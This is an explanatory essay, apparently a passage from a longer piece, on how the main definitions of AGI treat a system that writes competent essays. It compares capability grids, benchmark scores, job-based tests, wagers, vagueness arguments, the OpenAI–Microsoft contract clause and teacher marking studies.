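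Feser holds that intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. He thinks skill in mathematics, language and science results from this capacity but isn't intelligence itself. Similarly, water is clear and liquid at room temperature because of its chemical composition, but a different substance, such as heavy water, can have both properties. So something without intelligence might show the same skills.

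Feser argues that computers lack general intelligence. In terms borrowed from the philosopher John Searle, he says programs are sensitive only to the "syntax" of symbols (their physical form) and not to their "semantics" (their meaning). The letters "love" on a page usually express the concept of love, so a program that keeps track of the letters will tend to produce text that someone with the concept might write. It will sometimes slip, because people also write about love without using the word. More data can remove the slips, but Feser thinks the result is only a more convincing simulation. He compares it to stage magic. However good Penn and Teller's tricks become, we know they aren't doing real magic because we know they use sleight of hand and illusion.

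A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) raised the related objection to the *Nature* piece that a large enough look-up table could in principle handle the tasks by which Chen and colleagues define intelligence. The table would list every possible question with a good answer beside it, so a machine would only have to find the right row. It might produce excellent essays without doing anything one would call thinking.

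The example shows that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence, but it is weak evidence about actual programs because the table would have to be so large. If an assignment can be any string of 50 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, the table needs 10,000 to the power of 50 rows, which is a 1 followed by 200 zeros. The number of atoms in the observable universe is roughly a 1 followed by 80 zeros. Most of the strings would be nonsense, but the table would still be far too large to be practical without them. A program that fits in a data center and handles new assignments has to produce its answers by a method that needs far less storage, and people disagree about whether that method amounts to thinking.

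Several of Feser's readers asked what difference his view makes in practice. One asked him to name a task that computers will never do because it requires intelligence. Another pointed out that a computer able to do any human job, or to make revolutionary discoveries unaided, would have enormous consequences whether or not it was "really" intelligent. A defender replied that the machine would not understand what it was doing, however impressive its output, and that Feser was not making a prediction about performance.

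The stage-magic comparison works because everyone agrees that real magic would need something other than sleight of hand, but there is no such agreement about thought. Neurons respond to electrical and chemical signals, not to meanings, so Feser's reasoning would seem to show that brains also merely simulate intelligence, unless human understanding involves something besides the brain. Feser can accept that it does, since he holds that the human intellect is immaterial. Someone who believes that brains understand needs another reason to deny that machines can. One of Feser's readers raised a version of this problem by asking how children learn what words mean, when they too have only sounds, sights and other people's behavior to go on.

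Even if Feser is right, his objection can't help anyone choose a test for AGI, because it applies equally to the essay, Goertzel's university degree and Nilsson's employment test. A machine might pass any of them by simulation. Many definitions of AGI, starting with Gubrud's in 1997, depend only on what a system can do. Someone who uses one of these definitions can agree with Feser that machines understand nothing and still say that AGI has been achieved.

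Hanson's version is more useful here because it describes a failure people can look for, which is giving wrong answers to questions where the concepts lead to one answer and the usual associations lead to another. An examiner can write such questions on purpose, but an ordinary essay assignment rarely requires the writer to answer one. A student or a program with a weak grasp of some point can usually write about something else.

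## The view that AGI requires much more than an essay

Someone can leave open whether a language model understands its essays and still deny that it is AGI, by arguing that AGI must also do many other things. Most formal definitions require other abilities, but they differ over which ones. We can compare the definitions by applying them to an imaginary system that writes excellent essays on any subject a teacher sets and does nothing else. Real language models do much more, but this system helps to show how much essay writing alone counts toward AGI under each definition.

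### A grid of level and generality

Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, published the "Levels of AGI" framework in 2023. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, reviewed nine earlier definitions and concluded that a good one should cover both level and generality, and should depend on what a system can do, however it does it. They do not require a body. Their grid has two columns for generality. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. The rows give the level:

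| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Short essay writing by language models | None |
| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
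| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The percentiles are harder to reach than they sound because they are measured among skilled adults. For writing in English, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English, so a Competent system writes at least as well as the middle person in that group. A system belongs in the general column only if it reaches the row's threshold on most cognitive tasks, so excelling at a few is not enough. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT and its rivals were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They therefore listed essay writing among the Competent narrow skills and rated ChatGPT as a whole "Emerging AGI."

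The imaginary essay writer would stay in the narrow column however well it wrote. If its essays beat those of 90% of skilled adults, it would rank with Grammarly, and if they beat everyone's, with AlphaFold, but it would be no closer to AGI. People who favor the essay bar can fairly object that writing on any subject is hardly a "clearly scoped task." The grid has no column between narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI systems, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the grid in 2025 for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five degrees based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. On such a scale, the essay writer would presumably rank above a chess program but far below a system that can also do arithmetic, plan a trip and learn a game.

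Morris and colleagues agree with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that generality is crucial, but think it has to come with adequate performance, so a model that writes code and does math without being reliably correct is not good enough. The AGI that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say has arrived is Emerging AGI on Morris and colleagues' grid, so part of the disagreement is about which level to call simply "AGI." Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches most older definitions, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adopts roughly that bar, the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Benjamin Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that a 2025 update of the DeepMind paper still rated the best systems as Emerging.

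The framework is less definite than the table suggests. Morris and colleagues did not choose the tasks or set the share of them that a system must pass. They expected that share to be very high, though probably not 100%, since generally intelligent people also perform unevenly. They also left open whether the people in the comparison may use tools. It is much easier to show that a system falls short, because one only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't. The imaginary essay writer would fail, for example, because it can't add two numbers.

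### A hundred points

*A Definition of AGI* supplies the list of tasks that the grid lacks. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of those models. The paper says an AGI must have at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and be at least as good at using them. To make this measurable, it borrows from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over about a century by studying how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. It scores an AI on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and sets AGI at 100.

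| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Even perfect essays would add at most 3 points out of 100 to a model's score in "A Definition of AGI". The paper gives 10 points for reading and writing, including one each for writing sentences, paragraphs and essays. Its sample essay task is to argue for or against making remote work the default for office jobs. In practice, a model that writes good essays would get all 3 writing points, because "A Definition of AGI" accepts a 4 out of 6 on the writing section of the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants,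 as enough for all three, provided the model hasn't memorized its answers. GPT-4 already had all 3, so later models can't raise their scores by writing better essays. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 because of other abilities, mainly reasoning, mathematics and hearing.

Writing well on any subject takes knowledge and a command of English, so a more generous count would also give the imaginary system every point for general knowledge and for reading and writing, plus the single point for writing speed. It would then have 21 points, still fewer than GPT-4.

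These numbers depend on the weights, and the authors acknowledge that giving every ability 10 points is only one reasonable choice. They also warn against relying on the total, because a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia, unable to store long-term memories. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores. A different weighting could make writing worth more than 3 points, but an essay would still provide no evidence that the system can hear or remember what happened last week.

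The scores are also for old models, so the 57% is weak evidence of how close the models of late 2026 are to this bar. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4, running in software that lets it work as an agent, would do better, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%. He also suspected that 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to test.

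### Whether workarounds should count

GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories is the most disputed score. The tests cover tasks like recalling what a user discussed yesterday, or following a new balance sheet format a colleague explained earlier in the week. A model's adjustable values normally stay fixed after training, so it doesn't learn from its conversations as a person does. Users get around this by giving the model a very long text to read, such as the record of earlier work, or by letting it search stored files. *A Definition of AGI* calls these workarounds "capability contortions," strengths that cover for a profound weakness elsewhere, and doesn't accept them as a replacement for memory.

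It is hard to exclude these workarounds on any consistent principle. People keep diaries and calendars, and nobody thinks them less intelligent for it. Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, which arguably uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic, yet *A Definition of AGI* tested GPT-5 in a mode that allows this. The paper also turns search tools off for questions about common sense and on for questions about current affairs. If the objection is that workarounds are slow or expensive, the paper would need to specify how slow or expensive is too much. If a system could do everything a well-educated adult does, but did some of it by consulting its own notes, it would be strange to deny that it was AGI.

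The best reply is that the workarounds are inadequate. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) argues that a long text can give a false impression of memory for a while but isn't practical over weeks or months, because the model starts afresh with every session. (Khoja is also one of the original paper's 33 authors.) The original paper adds that very long texts take a lot of computation to process and can overload the model's attention. An employee who had to reread their whole employment record every morning would have a similar problem, which would get worse each day as the record grew.

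This is a good argument for testing memory over a month or more, but a weaker one for banning notes and search in advance. If a system with notes still applied a client's preferences correctly after a month, it would have avoided the failure that Khoja and Hiscott describe. An essay can't test this kind of memory, because the model receives the assignment and writes the answer in one session, so forgetting everything between sessions wouldn't affect its mark.

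### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in terms of jobs rather than mental abilities, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models). The imaginary essay writer would fail every part of this definition. It isn't autonomous, because it waits for an assignment. It doesn't outperform people, because it only writes as well as a passing student. And a student essay has almost no economic value as a product. The student usually pays to take the course, and the teacher wants the essay as evidence of learning.

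Morris and colleagues place the bar in OpenAI's charter at about Exceptional AGI, two levels above Competent. They like economic value as a yardstick but see two difficulties with it. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as emotional understanding, may have no clear price. And a system might be able to do a job that nobody lets it do, for legal or social reasons, so the definition seems to make AGI depend partly on regulators and customers. The charter also doesn't specify whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues infer that it doesn't, since OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021.

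Measuring "most economically valuable work" is hard. According to the blog Tech Trenches, OpenAI's closest attempt is GDPval, which consists of one-off tasks from 44 occupations rather than whole jobs. The blog adds that OpenAI published no GDPval score when it launched Astra.

Others have proposed a financial target instead of a range of jobs. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested giving an AI $100,000 to see whether it could make $1 million within several months. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, when an AI might start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said he thought AGI had already been achieved, and noted that Fridman hadn't required the company to keep its value. Fortune (2026) reports that few researchers accept Fridman's definition, partly because it is narrower than the usual ones, which require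 a vast range of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* points out that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. A single commercial success, like a single good essay, is a weak test of AGI because a system might achieve it with a fairly narrow set of skills.

### Eight tasks out of ten

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, settled on a much more specific list when they made a bet on December 30, 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out ten tasks. Four are things they might expect of ordinary adults:

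- follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the plot and the characters' motives;
- do much the same with a new novel;
- write short biographies and obituaries, up to the standard of the *New York Times*, without inventing anything;
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it.

Two more require expert ability: writing persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. The last four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do: writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form a computer can check.

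If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Both agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. They ruled out using ten completely separate systems, so a patchwork like the Todai Robot would not count. They allowed some tailoring, on the scale of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work for each task.

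Four of the tasks consist of writing prose or scripts: the obituaries, the legal briefs, the books and the screenplays. A system that could write anything to a prizewinning standard but do nothing else would complete only those four, half of the eight needed. A system that wrote merely competent student essays might complete none, since a student can pass with an invented citation that would spoil an obituary or a brief.

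A reader who commented on the bet pointed out that the rules don't say how consistently a system has to succeed, and that a single brief without made-up cases could be a fluke. The judges have broad discretion and could require more. They have not ruled yet, but Marcus put Astra at one or two of the ten in September 2026, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

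### How efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to judging intelligence by skill at particular tasks. Developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice, and that skill may show very little about how the system would handle the next task. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His definition accounts for what the system knows at the start (its "priors"), how much practice it gets (its "experience"), and how far the test differs from what it has already met (the "generalization difficulty").

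In simplified form, each task contributes

generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and the measure averages this over a range of tasks. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill at the same unfamiliar task, the one that needed less practice is the more intelligent. The full formula also gives weight to how valuable each task is and how much skill it demands.

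Suppose a student and a language model both write essays that earn a B. The student has read hundreds of books, while the model's developers trained it on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. Their skill is equal, but on Chollet's measure the student looks far more efficient. The comparison is not entirely fair to the model, because the same training also taught it to translate, write code and do many other things. People also start life with a great deal that evolution has built in, which nobody knows how to measure.

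Even allowing for this, the hypothetical AI essay writer would do badly, because the usual student essay closely resembles countless examples available for training. A more revealing writing test would show the AI three examples of an invented form of argument with unfamiliar rules and ask it to write a fourth.

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests use puzzles instead of prose, and the newest, ARC-AGI-3, puts the system into unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard supporting software and 99.9% with software that let it keep more of its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize, which runs the test, doesn't regard such a score as proof of AGI because, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026), the games are limited and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. Chollet's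 definition provides a scale, but people would still have to agree where on it AGI begins.

### Why set the bar so high

Calling a system generally intelligent is partly a prediction about how it will do at tasks nobody has given it yet. This is the main reason for a high bar, and both critics of early AGI claims and most people who write definitions share it. In their reply to the *Nature* comment, quoted by the blog New Savanna (2026), Marcus and his co-authors argue that benchmarks isolate narrow skills and leave out real-world context, which makes it hard to distinguish true generalization from pattern recognition. Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new skills as essential because developers can't prepare a system for every possible use. By this reasoning, an essay assignment is a benchmark with one item. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, but most jobs also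 involve situations that nobody described in advance.

Todd has a more practical reason. AI that can do only some of what people do remains a tool that makes workers more productive. AI that could do nearly all of it would be more like an addition to the workforce, and it could speed up scientific research, including research on AI itself. Todd wants to keep the word "AGI" for the second kind, because if people hear that AGI is already here and see little change, they may conclude that it was never a big deal. Someone who doubts that human-level AI would have such dramatic effects has less reason to save the word for it.

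A common complaint, which several readers made to Marcus and Brundage, is that most people would fail some of these tasks, since hardly anyone can write a Pulitzer-caliber book or make a Nobel-caliber discovery. A system can fail only two of the ten, so even one that passed the six expected of ordinary adults and experts would need two of the four that stretch the most proficient humans. The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026) also says that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence, and accuses Marcus of retreating to them after helping to write the ten-ability definition. Marcus and Brundage published their list ten months before that definition appeared, so he wasn't retreating to a newly invented test, but the complaint that the list is too hard doesn't depend on the dates.

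Competent AGI is also beyond almost everyone, although it sounds like an average person's level. The median is taken task by task, among people who have the skill in question, and a median accountant is unlikely to match the median translator, programmer and chemist at their own work. Nobody outperforms other people at most economically valuable work, either. *A Definition of AGI* says that a score of 100 stands for mastery of all the abilities tested, which goes well beyond a college degree. Three of the points are for producing images and short videos, and few well-educated adults could earn all three without a camera.

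Todd replies that beating a randomly chosen person isn't very interesting, because employers hire specialists. This is a good answer if the definition is meant to tell us when machines could take over most work, but a poor one if it is meant to decide whether a machine has the kind of intelligence an ordinary person has. Chen and colleagues' rule of dropping any requirement that no human meets is better for that second purpose. Chollet's approach mostly avoids the complaint, since ordinary people pick up unfamiliar games without much trouble.

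Accepting the complaint would lower the level of performance that AGI requires, but AGI would still require about as much generality. If Marcus and Brundage cut their list to the four tasks for ordinary adults, the imaginary essay writer might learn to write the obituaries, but it still couldn't follow a film or play a new video game.

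## The view that there is no line worth drawing

Because there are so many competing thresholds for AGI, some people conclude that "Is it AGI?" has no useful yes-or-no answer. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to the Bay Area as the destination of a long drive, clear from far away but vague on arrival. A driver leaving Chicago only has to head west, but somewhere past Sacramento it becomes unclear whether the trip is over, and anyone who wants to reach a particular house needs an address.

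The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier said much the same to TRT World. He said that differing definitions of AGI hardly mattered while it was very far away, but that as it gets closer, "details of the terrain come into view." Bostrom described the leading systems of the time as general, but too weak at long tasks and physical tasks to fully replace human workers. That description would be more useful to an employer than a ruling on whether the systems were AGI.

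Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that AGI is a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When the term only had to distinguish AGI from narrow AI, almost any definition would do. But machines improved unevenly, and by 2026 they had met some definitions and were far short of others. If they had improved evenly, from a preschooler's level to a high school student's to a PhD's, they might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Toner thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

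### From an essay to a job in small steps

Imagine five systems. The first writes a passing essay, the second writes a top-mark essay, the third completes a whole course, the fourth earns a degree, and the fifth holds down a job that normally requires one. Many people would say that the first isn't AGI and that the fifth is, or nearly is. Yet no single step from one system to the next looks like the arrival of general intelligence, and the steps can be made smaller by adding systems that earn one more mark or complete one more assignment. But if the first system isn't AGI, and no step turns a system that isn't AGI into one that is, then the fifth isn't AGI either.

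This is a version of the sorites paradox, an ancient Greek puzzle about heaps. One grain of wheat isn't a heap, and adding one grain never seems to make the difference, so a million grains aren't a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) points out that the argument works equally well in reverse. If the system with the job is AGI, and losing one small ability never changes that, then the system that writes a passing essay is AGI too. But the same reasoning would eventually make a pocket calculator AGI, so it can't justify the essay bar.

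Most philosophers who work on vagueness think the argument contains a mistake, though they disagree about where. Some hold that a sharp line separates heaps from other piles but that we can't find out where it is. Others, the supervaluationists, consider every acceptable way of making the vague word precise. They count a sentence as true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. On this account, "a pocket calculator is AGI" is false. "Current language models are AGI" is true on some definitions and false on others, so it is neither true nor false.

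That fits the no-line view rather well, and it shows that a word can have clear cases without a sharp boundary. It doesn't end the argument over essays, however, because someone has to decide which definitions are acceptable, and people who want a high bar would reject one that requires only a competent essay.

The sorites problem is also harder for AGI than for heaps. A true sorites series orders its cases along one dimension, such as height for "tall," but the five systems differ along several. Going from a passing essay to a top-mark one improves a single skill, while completing a course also takes memory over several months, and a job involves coworkers and changing aims. One system might write brilliant essays but never finish a course, while another scrapes through every course with dull essays. To judge which is closer to AGI, we must first decide how much each ability counts.

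### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes a way to find out whether people disagree about the world or only about a word. His opening example comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them, and onlookers argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. They agree about where the man and the squirrel went and differ only over what "go round" means.

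To test whether a dispute is verbal, Chalmers bans the disputed word and looks for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about. Settling that sentence must also settle at least part of the original dispute. If there is no such sentence, the dispute was verbal. When people argue over a definition, Chalmers recommends replacing the word with two new ones, one for each side's meaning, and asking what the parties would say about each.

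Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called the language models of 2023 AGI, while Morris and colleagues called them only "Emerging AGI." Let AGI₁ be a system that does a wide range of tasks at least as well as an unskilled person, and AGI₂ one that matches the median skilled adult at most of them. Both sides would probably have agreed that the models were AGI₁ but not AGI₂, in which case their dispute was mostly about what "AGI" means.

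The dispute about the 2026 *Nature* comment, by contrast, would continue without the word "AGI," because Chen and colleagues disagree with Quattrociocchi and colleagues about whether high scores on known tasks show that a model can cope in unfamiliar conditions. That is a question about models, which people can investigate with experiments. Feser's objection would also remain, since he denies that any program understands what it writes. His position would be hard to state if we also banned "understand," "meaning" and "concept," but Chalmers allows that a few ideas may be so basic that a real disagreement about them can't be put in other words.

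Much of the quarrel over whether critics have moved the goalposts is about what "AGI" means. Chalmers discusses the argument about whether Pluto is a planet, in which people might also disagree about whether to respect tradition. Agreeing about tradition would resolve the argument, but only by fixing what "planet" means, so he doesn't count the disagreement about tradition as one about Pluto. Similarly, establishing what the founders of AGI research had in mind can show whether a critic has been consistent, but it won't reveal anything new about a language model.

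The test also turns the question of whether an essay-writing system is AGI into a more useful one about what else the system can do. The two sides may well disagree about that.

### Whether "human-level" is a fixed property

Many definitions draw the line by comparing machines with people. Majumdar argues in a mathematical paper, *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), that "human-level" has no fixed reference point. People differ in schooling, culture and the tools they use, and nobody has settled which tasks should count or how to combine the results. Majumdar also argues that humans aren't general in any formal sense. They do well at tasks their surroundings have prepared them for, and they often fail at tasks that are trivial for a machine, such as arithmetic with very large numbers.

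Majumdar therefore treats AGI as a relation and writes it as

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B),

where A is the system, T is a family of tasks, μ is how often each task comes up, Π is the measure of performance, and B is a budget of time, computing power and other resources. A system has to meet nine requirements to qualify. The one for breadth is that, when tasks are drawn at random according to μ, its performance must reach a set threshold on all but a small fraction of them, δ.

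Suppose δ is 5%, and a system writes good essays but can't add. If 97% of the tasks are essays and 3% are sums, it fails 3% of the time and meets the requirement. If the mix changes to 94% essays and 6% sums, the same system fails 6% of the time and no longer meets it. Majumdar overstates the result by saying that arbitrarily small changes in the mix can have this effect. The proof covers only changes larger than δ, and a very small change is enough only when the system is already very close to the limit.

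Majumdar concludes that "this system is AGI" is undefined unless the speaker specifies the tasks and other details, and that predicting a date for AGI without doing so is a category error. This seems too strict. "Tall" also depends on a comparison, since a tall jockey may be shorter than every player on a basketball team, but people use the word easily because context usually makes the comparison clear. Context often doesn't do this for AGI, so asking for the details is reasonable. Marcus and Brundage gave many of them when they listed the ten tasks in their bet. Majumdar's argument is a good reason to state one's bar in full, but it doesn't show that every bar is pointless.

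### Whether AGI would be a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to watching for AGI's arrival. Their essay *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb made sense as a goal for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt whether it had gone off, and because its use changed the world at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither to be true of AGI.

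Some people who hold this view think nobody will be able to tell when AGI has been built, because every kind of definition has a serious flaw. Some definitions, like the one in OpenAI's charter, depend partly on what people allow AI to do, such as running large medical experiments, which no laboratory test can settle. Other definitions require humanlike reasoning or understanding, which is hard to observe from outside. Most rely on test scores, which encourages developers to build systems that do well on the tests but aren't much use elsewhere.

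Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's economic effects to be slow. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread through the economy, because companies had to develop products, train workers and reorganize. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%. They conclude that if a company declares it has built AGI, businesses and governments have no reason to change their plans.

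This second argument is a forecast, and it could be wrong if AGI speeds up AI research, as Todd suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that self-improving AI might have some sudden effects, and they want early warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this danger, since AGI could arrive long before self-improvement or long after it.

So even they think some thresholds are worth watching for. Toner suggests naming such thresholds directly. Someone worried about runaway progress could talk about fully automated AI research, and someone worried about AI becoming independent of people could talk about AI that no longer needs them for energy or chips. These phrases have borderline cases too (it is hard to say exactly when research is "fully" automated), but it is much clearer what evidence would count.

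### A contract that depended on AGI

Sometimes people can't avoid the term AGI because they have already made something depend on it. Chalmers gives contracts as an example of where a verbal question has real consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses, but there was at least one exception at the time, OpenAI's obligations to Microsoft. Bostrom had joked to TRT World that, for practical purposes, AGI was the level of intelligence at which OpenAI chose to end those obligations.

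The arrangement began in July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI later explained that its nonprofit board would determine when it had attained AGI. An AGI system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft," as quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, Microsoft could have kept the models it already had but risked losing access to later ones. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop its own AGI.

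The published definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is very hard to apply when billions of dollars depend on the answer. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a private agreement from 2023 used a financial test instead. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This test is more precise than the charter's definition, but somebody would still have to judge what a system was "able" to earn, and like other financial targets it is a weak test of generality.

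Microsoft and OpenAI signed a non-binding memorandum in September 2025 and reached a full agreement in October. Under the agreement, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI, and the companies would share revenue until the panel verified it. Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. But it would now have rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI, so it had less to lose from a declaration than before.

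The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized the companies for publishing no definition, no criteria and no names for the panel. It also noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August, and that in March OpenAI had described the first AGI as just one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Someone can believe that progress is gradual and still sign a contract with a cutoff, but the cutoff needs clear rules, and if any existed, they weren't public.

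In a joint statement with Microsoft on February 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. The companies then amended the agreement, and the terms OpenAI (2026) published on April 27 give Microsoft a non-exclusive license to models and products through 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." The announcement doesn't mention AGI, the panel or the research methods. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it was gone. Under these terms, OpenAI's statement in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived did not affect the payments or the license.

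OpenAI and Microsoft did need a line, because a payment either continues or stops, but they ended up using dates. Voting laws similarly set the age at 18 because a birthday is easy to check, even though people mature gradually. An essay test would also have been fairly easy to check. But if the 2019 agreement had used one, OpenAI could have withheld its new models from Microsoft as soon as one of them earned a passing mark, years before anyone was close to automating most work.

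## What a good mark on an essay shows

A contract that tied AGI to a competent essay would still need to define "competent." It could mean an essay that passes, one that earns about a typical student's mark, one that earns a top mark, or one that a marker can't tell from a student's work. An essay can meet one of these standards and miss another. For example, a polished essay might get an A from a teacher who suspects that a machine wrote it.

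### The whaling essay

In February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's public release, a researcher was checking forecasts from a 2016 survey of AI experts. One item in the survey was writing a high school history essay that would earn "high grades" and get past plagiarism-detection software. The sample question was about the whaling industry's effect on the industrial revolution. The researcher decided that AI couldn't yet write such an essay.

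There was little evidence. One history teacher had judged two ChatGPT essays below average, giving them 9 out of 20 or lower. A university essay on social policy had narrowly passed with 53, apparently after some selection of the better paragraphs. Antony Aumann, a philosophy professor at Northern Michigan University, had read a paper on burqa bans that he thought was easily the best in the class, and the student then admitted using ChatGPT. The researcher didn't count that paper because the student might have written some of it.

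A reader then gave ChatGPT the survey's own question, told it to write as the highest-scoring student in the class, and asked for 1,200 words. The essay came to fewer than 500. It covered lamp oil, harpoon guns, trade routes, corsets and the near extinction of some whales in a tidy order, but it didn't name a single person, company or year. The reader sent it to a friend who taught history, and she gave it 5, or perhaps 6, out of 9 on the scale for British pupils aged 14 to 16. She liked the grammar and structure but wanted deeper analysis and more specific history.

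On that scale, 5 is a strong pass and 7 is roughly an A in the older system. Readers disagreed about whether ChatGPT had done what the survey described. One suspected that it had, and mentioned both middling grades on undergraduate work and school homework that looked too good to be true. The reader who had commissioned the essay said a 5 was not quite a high mark, but noted that it was only one example.

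Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify what mark the essay must get. The whaling essay passed comfortably, but its mark was only near the middle of the scale. The survey didn't require an essay to look like a student's work. Plagiarism detectors compare a text with existing ones, so newly composed sentences usually pass, even if they sound mechanical.

### Blind marking in 2023

One essay and one teacher are weak evidence. A much larger comparison appeared that April, when Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023), in *AI, write an essay for me*, reported the scores that 111 secondary school teachers had given to 270 short essays. The researchers took 90 topics from an online forum where high school students post English essays for feedback, with one student essay on each. They then asked two versions of ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for an essay of about 200 words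 on every topic. Most teachers marked six essays, without knowing which ones a machine had written, and scored them from 0 to 6 on seven criteria. These are some of the averages:

| Criterion | Students | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and completeness | 3.58 | 4.24 | 4.54 |
| Logic and composition | 3.64 | 4.29 | 4.64 |
| Expressiveness and comprehensiveness | 3.42 | 3.90 | 4.23 |
| Language mastery | 3.90 | 5.03 | 5.25 |
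| **All seven criteria** | **3.69** | **4.36** | **4.68** |

ChatGPT's biggest lead was in command of English, where the students were at a disadvantage because they weren't native speakers. But GPT-4 also led by a full point on logic and composition, so better English probably doesn't explain its whole lead, though a teacher may well rate an argument higher when it reads smoothly.

The assignment suited ChatGPT because topics such as whether schools should teach students to cooperate or to compete need no research, so the model's tendency to invent facts and sources hardly mattered. The students had also posted their essays to get help with them, and some may have been drafts. The trial is good evidence that ChatGPT could write better short opinion pieces than learners of English, but weaker evidence about essays for a university course.

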